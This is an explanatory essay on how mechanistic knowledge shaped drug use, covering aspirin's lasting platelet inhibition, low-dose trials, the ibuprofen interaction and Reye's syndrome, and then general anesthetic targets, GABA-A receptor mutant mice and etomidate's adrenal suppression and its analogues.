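Aspirin's effect on platelets lasts because they can't repair the damage. Platelets are fragments of larger bone marrow cells called megakaryocytes, and they have no nucleus, so they make very little new protein. Once aspirin has attached its acetyl group to a platelet's cyclooxygenase, that platelet makes almost no thromboxane for the rest of its life. Roth and Majerus found in 1975 that the chemical change and the loss of platelet function both lasted as long as the platelet did. The cells lining blood vessels have nuclei, and cells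 with nuclei can replace the enzyme within four to six hours, according to Patrono, Burn and colleagues (2025), in *Platelet activation, aspirin, and cancer*.

Platelets live for seven to ten days, and Patrono and colleagues estimate that 10 to 12 percent of those in the blood are new each day. If a dose of aspirin blocks every platelet and the marrow replaces a tenth of them daily, the unblocked share after *t* days is *t*/10. If the dose also blocks the megakaryocytes, so that the platelets they release for the first two days are already blocked, the share is (*t* − 2)/10 from the second day on.

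| Days after a single dose | Unblocked, if aspirin affects only platelets in the blood | Unblocked, with a two-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% |

The replacement rate agrees with an early measurement. Hamberg, Svensson and Blombäck (1978), in *A method for measurement of platelet regeneration in man*, followed two people after a dose and found that half of the enzyme activity returned in 4.2 days in one and 4.8 days in the other, or 10 to 12 percent a day at a steady pace.

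The lag before the enzyme recovers matters because platelets clump less only above 95 percent inhibition. If a tenth of them were working normally after 24 hours, a daily tablet would wear off before the next one. *Inhibition of platelet prostaglandin synthetase by oral aspirin* (1978) reported that a 325-milligram dose disabled 89 percent of the enzyme and that no activity returned for two days, which suggested that aspirin had also reached the megakaryocytes, the marrow cells that produce platelets. This was hard to check because it would mean repeatedly taking marrow samples from volunteers, and megakaryocytes make up only about 0.1 percent of the marrow.

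Mallah, Petrucci and colleagues (2025), in *Aspirin inhibition and recovery of cyclooxygenase activity and thromboxane biosynthesis*, tested aspirin in two lines of human megakaryocyte-like cells. One exposure cut the cells' thromboxane production by 85 to 90 percent, and production took two to three days to recover. The effect of small exposures accumulated, so a concentration expected to block 28 percent of production when given once blocked 89 percent after two days of daily treatment. These cell lines, at least one of which came from a patient with leukemia, may not behave exactly like healthy marrow, but the timing fits the lag in people well.

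### How this justified smaller doses

The same accumulation happens in the blood. If a small daily dose disables only half of the platelet enzyme that is still working, 50 percent works after the first dose. By the next morning new platelets have raised this to 55 percent, and the second dose halves it to about 28 percent. After the seventh dose only about 9 percent works, even if aspirin does not affect the megakaryocytes at all. The effect does not accumulate in the vessel wall, because the cells there replace their enzyme long before the next tablet.

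In 1982 Patrignani, Filabozzi and Patrono showed that this works in people. Healthy volunteers took 0.45 milligrams per kilogram a day, roughly 30 milligrams for an adult of average weight. Within a week their platelets made almost no thromboxane, while the prostaglandins in their urine, including a breakdown product of prostacyclin, did not fall significantly. *Measurement of Thromboxane Biosynthesis in Health and Disease* reports that a single dose of 100 milligrams already achieves the full effect on platelets, so larger doses do not inhibit them further. Platelets are also exposed to a higher concentration of aspirin than most tissues are, because they pass through the blood vessels of the gut before the liver breaks any of it down.

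Low doses of aspirin reduce prostacyclin less than thromboxane, but they don't spare it as completely as the simple account of platelets and vessel walls would suggest. The urinary prostaglandins in the 1982 experiment came largely from the kidneys. Knowles and Warner (2019), in *Anti-platelet drugs and their necessary interaction with endothelial mediators*, cite measurements of prostacyclin from the whole body, in which 80 milligrams of aspirin reduced thromboxane by about 80 percent and prostacyclin by about 50 percent. At 325 milligrams, the reductions were 95 and 70 percent.

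Doctors had earlier given 900 to 1,500 milligrams of aspirin a day for the heart. The lower dose mainly benefits the stomach. Patrono and colleagues report that 75 to 100 milligrams a day roughly doubles the risk of bleeding from the upper gut, while painkilling doses taken several times a day roughly quadruple it. In one trial, 7 percent of elderly patients with arthritis had ulcers after twelve weeks on 81 milligrams, compared with 6 percent on placebo. The remaining risk probably comes from aspirin's effect on platelets, since clopidogrel, which inhibits platelets without affecting cyclooxygenase, raises the risk of bleeding by a similar amount. If so, no dose of aspirin can prevent clots without causing some bleeding.

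### What doctors learned without the mechanism

Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in Glendale, California, noticed in the 1940s that patients who chewed aspirin gum after a tonsil operation sometimes bled badly. He reasoned that a drug that made people bleed might also prevent clots in the arteries of the heart, and began giving it to middle-aged men. By 1956 he had reported on about 8,000 of them and claimed that none had had a heart attack. Craven had no comparison group, and his result is not believable, because even if aspirin worked as well as later trials found, dozens of these men should have had heart attacks. He published in small regional journals, and few doctors noticed. Still, a side effect had led him to use aspirin to prevent heart attacks about twenty years before Vane's experiments, and later trials showed that it helps.

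In the late 1960s researchers found that aspirin made platelets less likely to clump, again without knowing why. This was enough to prompt the first randomized trial, which Peter Elwood, Archie Cochrane and their colleagues ran in Wales and published in 1974. They gave 1,239 men who had recently had a heart attack either 300 milligrams of aspirin a day or a placebo. After a year, deaths were 25 percent lower in the aspirin group, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

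In 1988 the ISIS-2 trial settled whether aspirin prevents deaths after a suspected heart attack, which no measurement of thromboxane could have done. The trial enrolled 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals within 24 hours of a suspected heart attack and randomly assigned them to aspirin (160 milligrams a day for a month), the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. Over five weeks, 9.4 percent of patients on aspirin died of heart or vascular disease, compared with 11.8 percent of those on placebo. The rate was 8.0 percent among patients who received both drugs and 13.2 percent among those who received neither. Aspirin prevented about one death for every 42 patients treated, at a cost of pennies.

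Doctors also needed trials to learn who should take aspirin. It stops platelets from clumping, which prevents clots but also keeps wounds from sealing, and doctors can't tell from the mechanism alone which effect matters more for a given patient. The balance clearly favors aspirin for people who have already had a heart attack or stroke, but often doesn't for others. Patrono and colleagues describe a trial in 12,546 people at moderate risk, where 4.3 percent of those on aspirin and 4.5 percent of those on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a related event. In another, of 15,480 people with diabetes, aspirin reduced such events by 12 percent. In about 19,000 healthy older people, it didn't prolong survival free of dementia and disability.

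The explanation seems to have had more influence on the dose. In 1991 a Dutch trial in 3,131 patients who had had a minor stroke or a transient ischemic attack found that 30 milligrams a day protected them as well as 283. It's hard to imagine anyone testing a tenth of an ordinary tablet without the thromboxane measurements. But doctors could have used cruder methods to find the dose above which more aspirin stops helping. *Aspirin Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Thrombosis* describes a study of doses from 50 to 3,900 milligrams that used tests of platelet function and the bleeding time, which is how long a small cut takes to stop bleeding. The effect peaked at about 100 milligrams a day. Neither test requires any knowledge of cyclooxygenase. However, they could not have shown whether a low dose left prostacyclin alone, which was one of the main reasons researchers looked for a low dose.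 The explanation probably brought small doses into use some years earlier than trial and error would have.

Even so, American doctors went on prescribing both 81 and 325 milligrams for decades. The ADAPTABLE trial (2021) compared the two doses in 15,076 patients with established heart or vascular disease. Over about two years, 7.28 percent of those assigned to the lower dose died or were hospitalized for a heart attack or stroke, compared with 7.51 percent of those assigned to the higher dose. Major bleeding was equally rare in both groups. The result fits the idea that 81 milligrams has the full effect on platelets, but more than 40 percent of the patients assigned to 325 milligrams switched to the smaller tablet, which would have hidden a modest difference in either direction. *Resveratrol as a Potential Platelet Inhibitor in Aspirin-Resistant Diabetic Patients* reports no difference between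 the doses among patients with diabetes either.

### Attempts to improve on one tablet a day

Diabetes, obesity and inflammation can speed up the replacement of platelets. If a patient replaces 20 percent a day instead of 10, and aspirin doesn't affect the new ones, a fifth of the platelets work normally by the time of the next tablet. A second tablet in the evening would halve that, so the mechanism gives a reason to take aspirin twice a day. The laboratory evidence is ambiguous. In *Aspirin Dosing Frequency and Dose Influence Thromboxane Suppression*, a study from June 2026, patients with heart disease had half as much thromboxane in their clotted blood when they took 162 milligrams twice a day as when they took 81 milligrams once. But they were also taking four times as much aspirin, and the difference between 162 milligrams twice a day and 325 once was not significant. Their platelets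 clumped about equally on every schedule.

Henry, Aboyans and colleagues tested whether taking aspirin twice a day prevents more heart attacks and deaths than taking it once. Their trial, ANDAMAN, reported in *Aspirin dosing after acute coronary syndrome with suspected aspirin resistance*, enrolled 2,484 patients who had just had a heart attack or a similar emergency and who had diabetes or another sign that aspirin might work poorly in them. Patients took 100 milligrams either once or twice a day. After 18 months, 7.7 percent of the twice-daily group and 8.8 percent of the once-daily group had died or had a heart attack, stroke or related event. The hazard ratio was 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.19, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or a small harm. Major bleeding was no more common in the twice-daily group.

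Several things could explain the disappointing result. The European Society of Cardiology's *Aspirin dosing after ACS* points out that the investigators chose patients by features such as diabetes and weight, without testing their platelets, so many of them may have had nothing to gain. Nearly all the patients were also taking a second drug that inhibits platelets by blocking a receptor called P2Y12. With that receptor blocked, a little leftover thromboxane may not matter much.

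Knowles and Warner go further and ask whether patients on a strong P2Y12 blocker need aspirin at all. These drugs make platelets more sensitive to prostacyclin, which aspirin reduces, so adding aspirin might work against them. Some trials support stopping aspirin early to reduce bleeding. But the PREMIUM trial left aspirin out from the moment doctors placed a stent after a major heart attack, and the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported in August that the trial failed to show this was as good as giving both drugs. The prostacyclin argument is therefore not yet enough reason for doctors to omit aspirin at that stage, although the trial didn't prove that aspirin helped.

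### A hazard that follows from the mechanism

Because ibuprofen blocks cyclooxygenase only temporarily, it can interfere with aspirin's lasting effect. If a patient takes ibuprofen first, it occupies the enzyme's tunnel and keeps the aspirin from reaching the amino acid it attaches to. Most of the aspirin is gone within an hour or so. When the ibuprofen later leaves the tunnel, the platelet's enzyme works again, and the patient doesn't get aspirin's lasting protection.

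Laboratory experiments had shown by the early 1980s that ibuprofen can interfere with aspirin's effect on platelets. In 2001 Garret FitzGerald's group, which had also given the early warning about COX-2 inhibitors, demonstrated this in people. Volunteers took 81 milligrams of aspirin and 400 milligrams of ibuprofen each morning for six days, two hours apart. When they took the aspirin first, it blocked their platelets for the whole day, but when they took the ibuprofen first, much of the effect had disappeared by the next morning. Three doses of ibuprofen a day interfered even if the aspirin came first, because some ibuprofen was still present from the evening before. Acetaminophen and rofecoxib, which hardly affect COX-1 in platelets, did not interfere.

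The FDA has advised since 2006 that people on ordinary low-dose aspirin should take a single dose of ibuprofen at least 30 minutes after it, or more than eight hours before. Those intervals are based on the chemistry. Studies of prescription records conflict on whether patients who combine the drugs have more heart attacks. Their obvious weakness is that people who need a lot of ibuprofen differ from those who don't, and nobody has run a large trial to find out. Of all the changes in how people take aspirin, this one depends most on the explanation, because without it doctors would have had no reason to ask a heart attack patient which drug they took first.

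### Pre-eclampsia

Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, usually with signs of damage to organs such as the kidneys, affects 2 to 8 percent of pregnancies. *The Road to Low-Dose Aspirin Therapy for the Prevention of Preeclampsia* (Walsh and Strauss, 2021) traces the use of aspirin to a 1985 discovery by Walsh's group. Normal placentas produced equal amounts of thromboxane and prostacyclin, but those of women with pre-eclampsia produced seven times as much thromboxane as prostacyclin. In a trial published the next year, 12 of 23 women on placebo developed the condition, compared with 2 of 21 on 60 milligrams of aspirin.

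The idea is older than that. Rottenstreich (2024), in *Controversies and Clarifications Regarding the Role of Aspirin in Preeclampsia Prevention*, begins with a 1978 report of one woman who did better on daily aspirin after two affected pregnancies, and dates the first randomized trials to 1985. The thromboxane finding gave researchers a good reason to continue, but it did not show how well the treatment would work. Two large trials of 60 milligrams found only modest benefits, and a 2007 analysis of 24 trials put the reduction at 10 percent. Later pooled analyses suggested that aspirin mainly prevents the cases that force an early delivery, and works best at 100 milligrams or more, started before the sixteenth week. In the ASPRE trial, 150 milligrams reduced these early cases from 4.3 to 1.6 percent among women at high risk. The dose is still disputed. In one study, 81 milligrams failed to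 inhibit the platelets of 29 percent of pregnant women, compared with 5 percent on 162, and American trials are comparing the two doses.

### Cancer: the evidence came before the explanation

People who take aspirin regularly seem to get less colorectal cancer, and researchers noticed this long before they had a convincing explanation. When they reexamined old heart trials, they also found fewer cancers and fewer metastases, the tumors that form when a cancer spreads, among patients who had taken aspirin. The strongest evidence comes from people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited fault in DNA repair that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. In the CAPP2 trial, those who took 600 milligrams a day for at least two years had about 44 percent fewer colorectal cancers over the following decade. No effect had been visible when the treatment ended, so such trials have to run for a long time to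 detect one.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues, whose work Patrono and colleagues describe, reported a possible mechanism for the effect on metastases. In mice, thromboxane made T cells, the immune cells that can kill cancer cells, less active by switching on a protein in them called ARHGEF1. The mice had fewer metastases in the lungs and liver when the researchers removed this protein from the T cells, removed COX-1 from the platelets alone, or gave aspirin. This would connect aspirin's known action on platelets to the spread of cancer, and suggests that a low dose should be enough. But mice replace their platelets faster than people do and need larger and more frequent doses, so the comparison with a daily tablet is uncertain.

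The most promising trial in patients, ALASCCA, appeared the same year. It tested 160 milligrams of aspirin a day for three years after surgery for colorectal cancer, and enrolled only people whose tumors had mutations in the PI3K pathway, a chain of signals that makes cells grow. Among patients with common mutations in the gene *PIK3CA*, the cancer returned within three years in 7.7 percent of those on aspirin and 14.1 percent of those on placebo. Among patients with other mutations in the pathway, the figures were 7.7 and 16.8 percent. Aspirin roughly halved the risk of recurrence in both groups, though the confidence intervals are wide.

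The mouse research could not have inspired this trial, which started enrolling patients years earlier. The idea of selecting patients by mutation came from a cohort study published in 2012. Among patients with *PIK3CA* mutations, aspirin users survived much longer than non-users, while other patients gained little from the drug. The researchers had examined *PIK3CA* because of a hypothesis about mechanism, based on experiments suggesting that aspirin damped the PI3K pathway by blocking COX-2. That reasoning may well be wrong for the doses in question. Patrono and colleagues describe a study in which 34 patients with colorectal cancer took up to 300 milligrams a day, and the drug had very little effect on COX-2 or its products in their tumors. The researchers seem to have identified the right patients using a doubtful explanation, and nobody has yet shown why the mutations matter.

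Picking out a subgroup like this is risky because the result may be due to chance. The ISIS-2 report illustrated this by dividing patients by star sign, and aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra. Other datasets did not always reproduce the *PIK3CA* finding, so it needed its own trial. ALASCCA is good evidence that the finding was more than chance, but other trials have been discouraging. ASCOLT tested 200 milligrams a day in 1,587 patients with colorectal cancer, not selected by mutation, and found no significant benefit. A trial in over 3,000 patients with breast cancer stopped early, with somewhat more recurrences and deaths on aspirin than on placebo.

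*Aspirin did not prevent recurrence after liver metastasis surgery* (Karolinska Institutet, 2026) describes ASAC, a trial in 428 Scandinavian patients whose doctors had removed or destroyed colorectal tumors that had spread to the liver. The patients took 160 milligrams of aspirin or a placebo for up to three years. *Aspirin Did Not Prevent Colorectal Cancer Return After Liver Metastasis Treatment* (Attobrah, 2026) gives the median time to recurrence or death as 1.13 years on aspirin and 1.40 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. Serious adverse events affected 7.8 percent of patients on aspirin and 1.9 percent on placebo. Three-year survival was also lower on aspirin, at 75.7 percent against 84.9 percent, although the trial was not designed mainly to measure survival. The investigators saw no sign that patients with *PIK3CA* mutations did better.

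ASAC is a setback for applying the mouse results directly to people. If aspirin frees T cells to destroy stray cancer cells, patients at such high risk of further spread looked like good candidates. Perhaps aspirin must be present before the cancer first spreads, or perhaps its effect in people is too small to matter after that.

The other result concerns the dose in Lynch syndrome. If aspirin prevents cancer through platelets, 100 milligrams should work as well as 600. BJS Academy's *Aspirin for cancer prevention in individuals with Lynch syndrome* (2026) summarizes CaPP3, which compared doses in 1,866 people. The hazard ratio for a first cancer was 0.97 for 100 milligrams against 600, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.42, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Serious bleeding affected nobody on 100 milligrams and 1.5 percent of people on 600. Patrono and colleagues, who include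 the trial's leader John Burn, had already said the preliminary results supported the platelet hypothesis. The results do give it some support, but the finding did not hold when the investigators counted only people who followed the protocol, and 300 milligrams did not meet the same standard. No theory of how aspirin works predicts that pattern, so it probably reflects the small number of cancers. The lower dose still looks attractive for patients because fewer people had serious bleeding on it.

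### Reye's syndrome

In 1963 the Australian pathologist Douglas Reye described children who seemed to be recovering from a viral infection and then began vomiting, became confused and fell into a coma. Their brains had swollen and their livers had filled with fat. About a third of the American children later reported to have Reye's syndrome died. Most had recently had influenza or chickenpox, and parents commonly gave aspirin for the fever.

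Around 1980, studies in several American states compared children who had Reye's syndrome with children who had had similar infections but not the syndrome. Those with the syndrome were much more likely to have taken aspirin. Manufacturers objected that parents of a desperately ill child might remember medicines better than other parents, and that doctors might be mistaking other diseases for the syndrome. The government announced plans for a warning label in 1982 and then withdrew them. A more careful federal study, published in 1987, found that 26 of 27 children with the syndrome had taken aspirin or a related drug, compared with 38 percent of 140 comparable children. By then the FDA had made the label compulsory.

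Parents had begun to switch to acetaminophen well before that, after the first public warnings. American doctors reported 555 cases of Reye's syndrome in the peak year of 1979–80, never more than 36 a year from 1987 on, and only one or two a year by the mid-1990s. Better diagnosis may explain some of the fall, since doctors learned to recognize certain inherited metabolic disorders that look much like Reye's syndrome, but it is unlikely to explain a drop that large and fast. Researchers suspect that salicylates injure mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, in children whose mitochondria are already strained by infection, but they have not settled how this happens or why so few children were vulnerable. Vane's explanation of aspirin, by then more than a decade old and the subject of a Nobel Prize, gave no reason to expect the danger.

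## What did finding the targets of general anesthetics make possible?

A general anesthetic makes a patient unconscious, blocks memory and keeps the body still during surgery, and then wears off. On October 16, 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon cut a tumor from the man's neck. By the end of the year, a London surgeon had amputated a leg under ether. Chemists had known of another anesthetic, nitrous oxide, since the 1770s. *Molecular and Integrative Physiological Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia* recounts that the dentist Horace Wells failed to anesthetize a patient with it in 1845, mainly because the gas is too weak to work alone.

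General anesthetics were harder to explain than aspirin because their molecular structures have so little in common. They include ether, chloroform, nitrous oxide and even xenon, a gas that forms almost no chemical bonds.

### Why oil pointed to membranes

Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton, working separately, found one property that the drugs shared. The better a substance dissolved in olive oil, the less of it they needed to stop tadpoles from swimming. Pharmacologists call this the Meyer-Overton rule.

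We can check the rule on gases that doctors have used in people. The usual measure of potency is the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration in the air sacs of the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. A potent gas has a low MAC. The oil-gas partition coefficient is the concentration of a gas in oil divided by its concentration in the air above, once the two have settled. If potency depends only on solubility in oil, multiplying the two numbers should give the same answer for every gas. With typical textbook values it nearly does:

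| Gas | MAC, in atmospheres | Oil-gas partition coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methoxyflurane | 0.0016 | 970 | 1.55 |
| Isoflurane | 0.0115 | 98 | 1.13 |
| Nitrous oxide | 1.04 | 1.4 | 1.46 |

Nitrous oxide is 650 times weaker than methoxyflurane, yet the products differ by less than 40 percent. The product is the amount of gas that would dissolve in oil at the anesthetic dose, about 1.1 to 1.6 liters of gas per liter of oil. So anesthetizing a patient seems to take roughly the same number of molecules in something oily, whichever anesthetic is used. The table also explains Wells's failure. Nitrous oxide has a MAC above one atmosphere, so even the pure gas, which would suffocate the patient, is not quite enough at ordinary pressure.

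The membrane around every cell is a double layer of fatty molecules, so it was the obvious oily place for anesthetics to act. *General Anesthetics* describes one version of this idea, in which bulky drug molecules collect in nerve cell membranes and make them swell. In a 1950 experiment that supported it, tadpoles immobilized with alcohol began to swim again when researchers raised the pressure above a hundred atmospheres, as if the pressure had reversed the swelling.

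But the membrane theory had trouble explaining anesthesia at the doses patients receive. Most of the studies that found anesthetics expand and loosen membranes used concentrations far above those in patients, according to *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action*. At realistic concentrations, the changes are about as large as those from warming the membrane by one degree, and a mild fever does that without causing unconsciousness.

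The rule also had exceptions. *Inhaled Anesthetics*, a review from 2024, notes that some oily molecules don't anesthetize at all. In the alcohols, potency rises as the carbon chain gets longer, then abruptly disappears at around 13 carbons, although even longer alcohols still dissolve well in fat. Some anesthetics come in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in oil but differ in strength. The difference is modest for the inhaled drugs, and smaller in animals than in isolated receptors. For the injected drug etomidate it is more than tenfold, which is very hard to explain unless the drug fits into something with a definite shape.

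### From membranes to a receptor

In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb, biophysicists at Imperial College London, showed that a protein could follow the Meyer-Overton rule with no fat present. They used luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, because they could measure its activity by its light. Each of a wide range of anesthetics dimmed the light at close to the concentration that anesthetizes animals, although the strongest was about 100,000 times as potent as the weakest. The drugs competed with luciferin, the molecule the enzyme normally acts on, so they evidently occupied the same pocket.

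The experiment removed the main reason for looking only at membranes, though it couldn't identify the target, because people have no luciferase. A protein with an oily pocket would follow the same rule, and a pocket of limited size would also explain why alcohols with very long chains don't work as anesthetics.

The best candidate was the GABA-A receptor. GABA is the brain's main inhibitory messenger, and the receptor is a channel made of five protein subunits, usually two α, two β and one γ. When GABA attaches, the channel opens, chloride flows in, and the nerve cell becomes less likely to fire. During the 1980s and 1990s, researchers found that many anesthetics strengthen this response at the doses used in patients. But anesthetics also affect many other proteins, so researchers still had to show that this effect was the one that caused anesthesia.

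*General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors* describes how the groups of Neil Harrison and Adron Harris took the first step in 1997. They swapped pieces between the GABA-A receptor and a related receptor that inhaled anesthetics don't enhance, until they had narrowed the difference down to two amino acids. When they replaced those two, the GABA-A receptor no longer responded to the inhaled anesthetic enflurane. A week later, another group reported that one amino acid in the receptor's β3 subunit was critical for injected anesthetics.

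Researchers could then breed a mouse with that one change. In this mouse, called β3(N265M), the amino acid methionine replaces asparagine at position 265 of the β3 subunit. According to *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors*, propofol and etomidate, two common injected anesthetics, no longer immobilize these mice or suppress their breathing, and are less effective at putting them to sleep. Low doses of etomidate still sedate them. In mice with a change at the same position in β2, etomidate still works as an anesthetic, but low doses don't sedate them.

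Evidence for a drug target is rarely this strong. Changing one amino acid out of hundreds in a single protein removed most of the anesthetic effect. The two kinds of mice also show that "anesthesia" is several effects, which the same drug produces through different versions of the receptor.

The altered mice, however, differ from normal mice in more than their resistance to the drugs. Abdulzahir, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Memory, Sedation, and Receptor Kinetics*, tested mice with the methionine change in either β2 or β3, and both did worse than normal mice on a memory task before receiving any anesthetic. That makes the mice a poor guide to how anesthetics block memory. For some years it was also unclear whether the drugs touch the altered amino acid. When Stewart, Pierce and colleagues (2014) examined the question in *Mutations at Beta N265 in γ-Aminobutyric Acid Type A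 Receptors*, chemical labeling had not shown any contact. In 2020 Ryan Hibbs's group published electron microscopy images of the receptor that showed etomidate and propofol bound where a β subunit meets an α subunit, right beside that position.

### Which anesthetics act elsewhere

Etomidate and propofol work largely through the GABA-A receptor. Ketamine, nitrous oxide and xenon have little effect on that receptor at ordinary doses. They mainly block the NMDA receptor, through which the excitatory messenger glutamate acts. Dexmedetomidine, a sedative common in intensive care, mimics noradrenaline at a third receptor.

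Isoflurane and its relatives, the vapors that most surgical patients breathe, are in between. β3(N265M) mice resist isoflurane only partly. *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated* shows that the drug still enhances the altered receptor, though less, so GABA-A receptors could contribute more than the modest amount researchers had inferred from these mice. The mice are a better test of the receptor's role in etomidate's effects. Potassium channels that quiet nerve cells also contribute to inhaled anesthesia. Mice without one of them, TREK-1, need more of several inhaled anesthetics.

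The membrane theory has been partly revived. *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects*, a 2025 review, describes evidence that chloroform and isoflurane dislodge an enzyme from fatty patches in the membrane, and that the enzyme then makes a signaling fat that opens TREK-1. If so, Meyer and Overton were right about where some anesthetics act, though the change in the membrane is local and works through a protein. Nobody yet knows how much of ordinary anesthesia depends on this pathway or, for any anesthetic, why quieting these particular cells removes consciousness.

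### Did the targets improve dosing?

The death rate from anesthesia fell greatly between Morton's time and the 1990s, when researchers found most of the evidence for anesthetics' targets. Early users of ether judged the dose by watching the patient. During the First World War, the American anesthetist Arthur Guedel made a chart of the signs to watch for in breathing, eye movements and muscle tone, so that people with little training could give ether to wounded soldiers.

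Edmond Eger and his colleagues introduced MAC in 1965, nineteen years before the luciferase experiment. It works because the gas evens out between the lungs, blood and brain within minutes, so an anesthetist can estimate the dose in the brain from the patient's exhaled breath. Measurements also showed that the required dose falls by about 6 percent with each decade of adult age and that opioids lower it further. Doses of different gases roughly add up, so half a MAC of nitrous oxide plus half a MAC of isoflurane keeps about half of patients still. None of this requires knowing a drug's target, and MAC applies equally well to drugs with different targets.

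Physiologists later found out what MAC measures, and this changed practice a little. In 1993 Joseph Antognini and Kevin Schwartz rearranged the blood supply of goats so that isoflurane reached mainly the brain. The concentration needed to stop the animals from moving rose from 1.2 to 2.9 percent. Anesthetics evidently keep the body still largely by acting on the spinal cord, and people lose consciousness at about a third of MAC. A patient who moves is therefore often unaware, and one who lies still after a muscle relaxant may be awake. This explanation is useful, but it concerns organs and doesn't depend on identifying any receptor.

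### Did they lead to better anesthetics?

The standard anesthetics also came before their targets were found. Chemists made hundreds of fluorine-containing vapors and kept the ones that didn't explode or poison the liver and that dissolved poorly in blood, because low solubility lets a patient go under and wake up faster. Isoflurane, sevoflurane and desflurane came out of that work. Propofol, now the usual drug for starting anesthesia, came from a program at the British company ICI in the early 1970s, in which researchers injected candidate compounds into mice and watched how quickly the animals fell asleep and recovered.

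Target-based design has added much less. In 2026 the FDA approved cipepofol, a close chemical relative of propofol, for starting anesthesia in adults having surgery. Xtalks' *FDA Approves Cypsedo (Cipepofol), A New IV Anesthetic for Surgery* reports that in a late-stage trial it worked about as often as propofol and caused injection pain in fewer patients. Its makers could check that it acts on the GABA-A receptor, but drug companies competed by adjusting successful molecules long before anyone knew about the receptor.

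The mouse experiments suggested that if β2 causes grogginess and β3 causes immobility, a drug that acted only on β3 might let patients wake with clearer heads. No such anesthetic has reached patients. A β3-only drug would still suppress breathing, because that effect also depends on β3, but anesthetists already manage this by ventilating patients.

### Etomidate and the adrenal glands

Etomidate is the best example of a hazard that understanding a drug's mechanism helped to address. Janssen Pharmaceuticals developed etomidate in the 1960s. *Etomidate Monotherapy for Perioperative Control of Hypercortisolism in a Mitotane-Intolerant Patient*, a case report from September 2026, reports that it began as an antifungal drug and that somebody noticed it was sedating. Doctors adopted it in the 1970s because it hardly lowers blood pressure, which matters for patients who are bleeding or have weak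 hearts. Some intensive care units then began infusing it continuously for days to keep patients on ventilators asleep.

In 1983 doctors in Glasgow reported that injured patients on etomidate infusions were dying more often. *Adrenocortical suppression in multiply injured patients* (Fellows, Bastow and colleagues, 1983) described the problem in three intensive care patients, who had shown signs of failing adrenal glands, with low levels of cortisol, a hormone the body needs to survive severe stress. Fellows's team then tested six more injured patients and found the same problem in three. Etomidate was the treatment all six affected patients had in common.

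Researchers soon traced the adrenal suppression to 11β-hydroxylase, the enzyme that carries out the last step in making cortisol. Etomidate blocks this enzyme at roughly a thousandth of the concentration needed for anesthesia, so the suppression lasts much longer than the anesthesia. Patients wake within minutes of a single dose, as the drug moves from the brain into other tissues. But etomidate's half-life in the body is about three to five and a half hours, and its concentration takes about ten half-lives to fall a thousandfold, so the adrenal glands can remain suppressed for a day or more.

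Doctors dealt with the immediate danger by counting deaths, measuring cortisol and stopping the infusions, before chemists could make much use of the findings about the enzyme. Those findings mattered for redesigning the drug. *Recent progress in the development of etomidate analogues* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts, which followed two main ideas.

One approach was to keep the drug from inhibiting 11β-hydroxylase. A nitrogen atom in etomidate binds the iron at the center of this enzyme, so chemists replaced the nitrogen with carbon. The resulting drug, carboetomidate, still anesthetizes rats but suppresses their adrenal glands about a thousand times less than etomidate does. It never reached human trials.

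The other idea was to make the drug disappear quickly. *Adrenocortical suppression and recovery after continuous hypnotic infusion* explains the reasoning behind these "soft" versions, which enzymes in the body break down into a much less potent acid. The first, MOC-etomidate, has a half-life of 4.4 minutes in rats. This was so short that an infusion required large amounts of the drug, and enough of the acid built up to keep the animals asleep anyway. Chen and colleagues say that worries about a breakdown product also held back carboetomidate.

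A longer-lasting soft version, ABP-700, did better in rats. Their cortisol was back to normal within 30 minutes of a two-hour infusion, while rats on etomidate had not recovered after three hours. Half-hour infusions didn't suppress the adrenal glands in healthy volunteers. But many volunteers had involuntary muscle movements, which knowledge of the GABA-A receptor and the adrenal enzyme hadn't clearly predicted. Some of these movements looked like seizures, and development stalled.

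The closest to the market is ET-26, also called moxetomidate, which the Chinese company Fosun is developing. In a mid-stage trial of 34 patients, everyone who received the chosen dose was ready for a breathing tube within seven minutes, and the researchers saw no muscle jerks in any of the 34. But Hu, Zheng and colleagues reported involuntary movements in 3 of 24 people, most of whom had liver disease, in *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and pharmacodynamics of intravenous methoxyethyl etomidate hydrochloride (ET-26-HCl)* (2026). Bulletin Express' *Fosun Pharma (600196) Announces Acceptance of Subsidiary’s New Drug Registration Application* (2026) reported in February that China's drug regulator had agreed to review an application for the drug's use in short operations.

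ET-26 keeps the nitrogen that binds the enzyme's iron. Its chemists changed only a side chain and then tested the drug's effect on cortisol. They knew which side effect to remove, but they could have learned that from a blood test without knowing about the enzyme. The drug whose design made the fullest use of the enzyme's role did not get past animal testing.

How much the redesign will help is also uncertain, because most patients now get a single dose of etomidate rather than an infusion. *Ketamine, Etomidate, and Mortality in Emergency Department Intubations*, an observational study of 1,810 critically ill adults, linked etomidate to 7.6 more deaths per 100 patients than ketamine. *Ketamine or Etomidate for Tracheal Intubation of Critically Ill Adults* (2025) randomly assigned 2,365 such patients to one of the two drugs. By day 28, 28.1 percent of the ketamine group and 29.1 percent of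 the etomidate group had died. The confidence interval ran from 4.5 fewer deaths per 100 patients on ketamine to 2.9 more, so etomidate may still cause some additional deaths, but not as many as the observational study suggested. Ketamine also caused more cardiovascular collapse during the procedure, in 22.1 percent of patients compared with 17.0 percent on etomidate. I'd trust the trial over the observational study, so a replacement that only spared the adrenal glands might save few lives.

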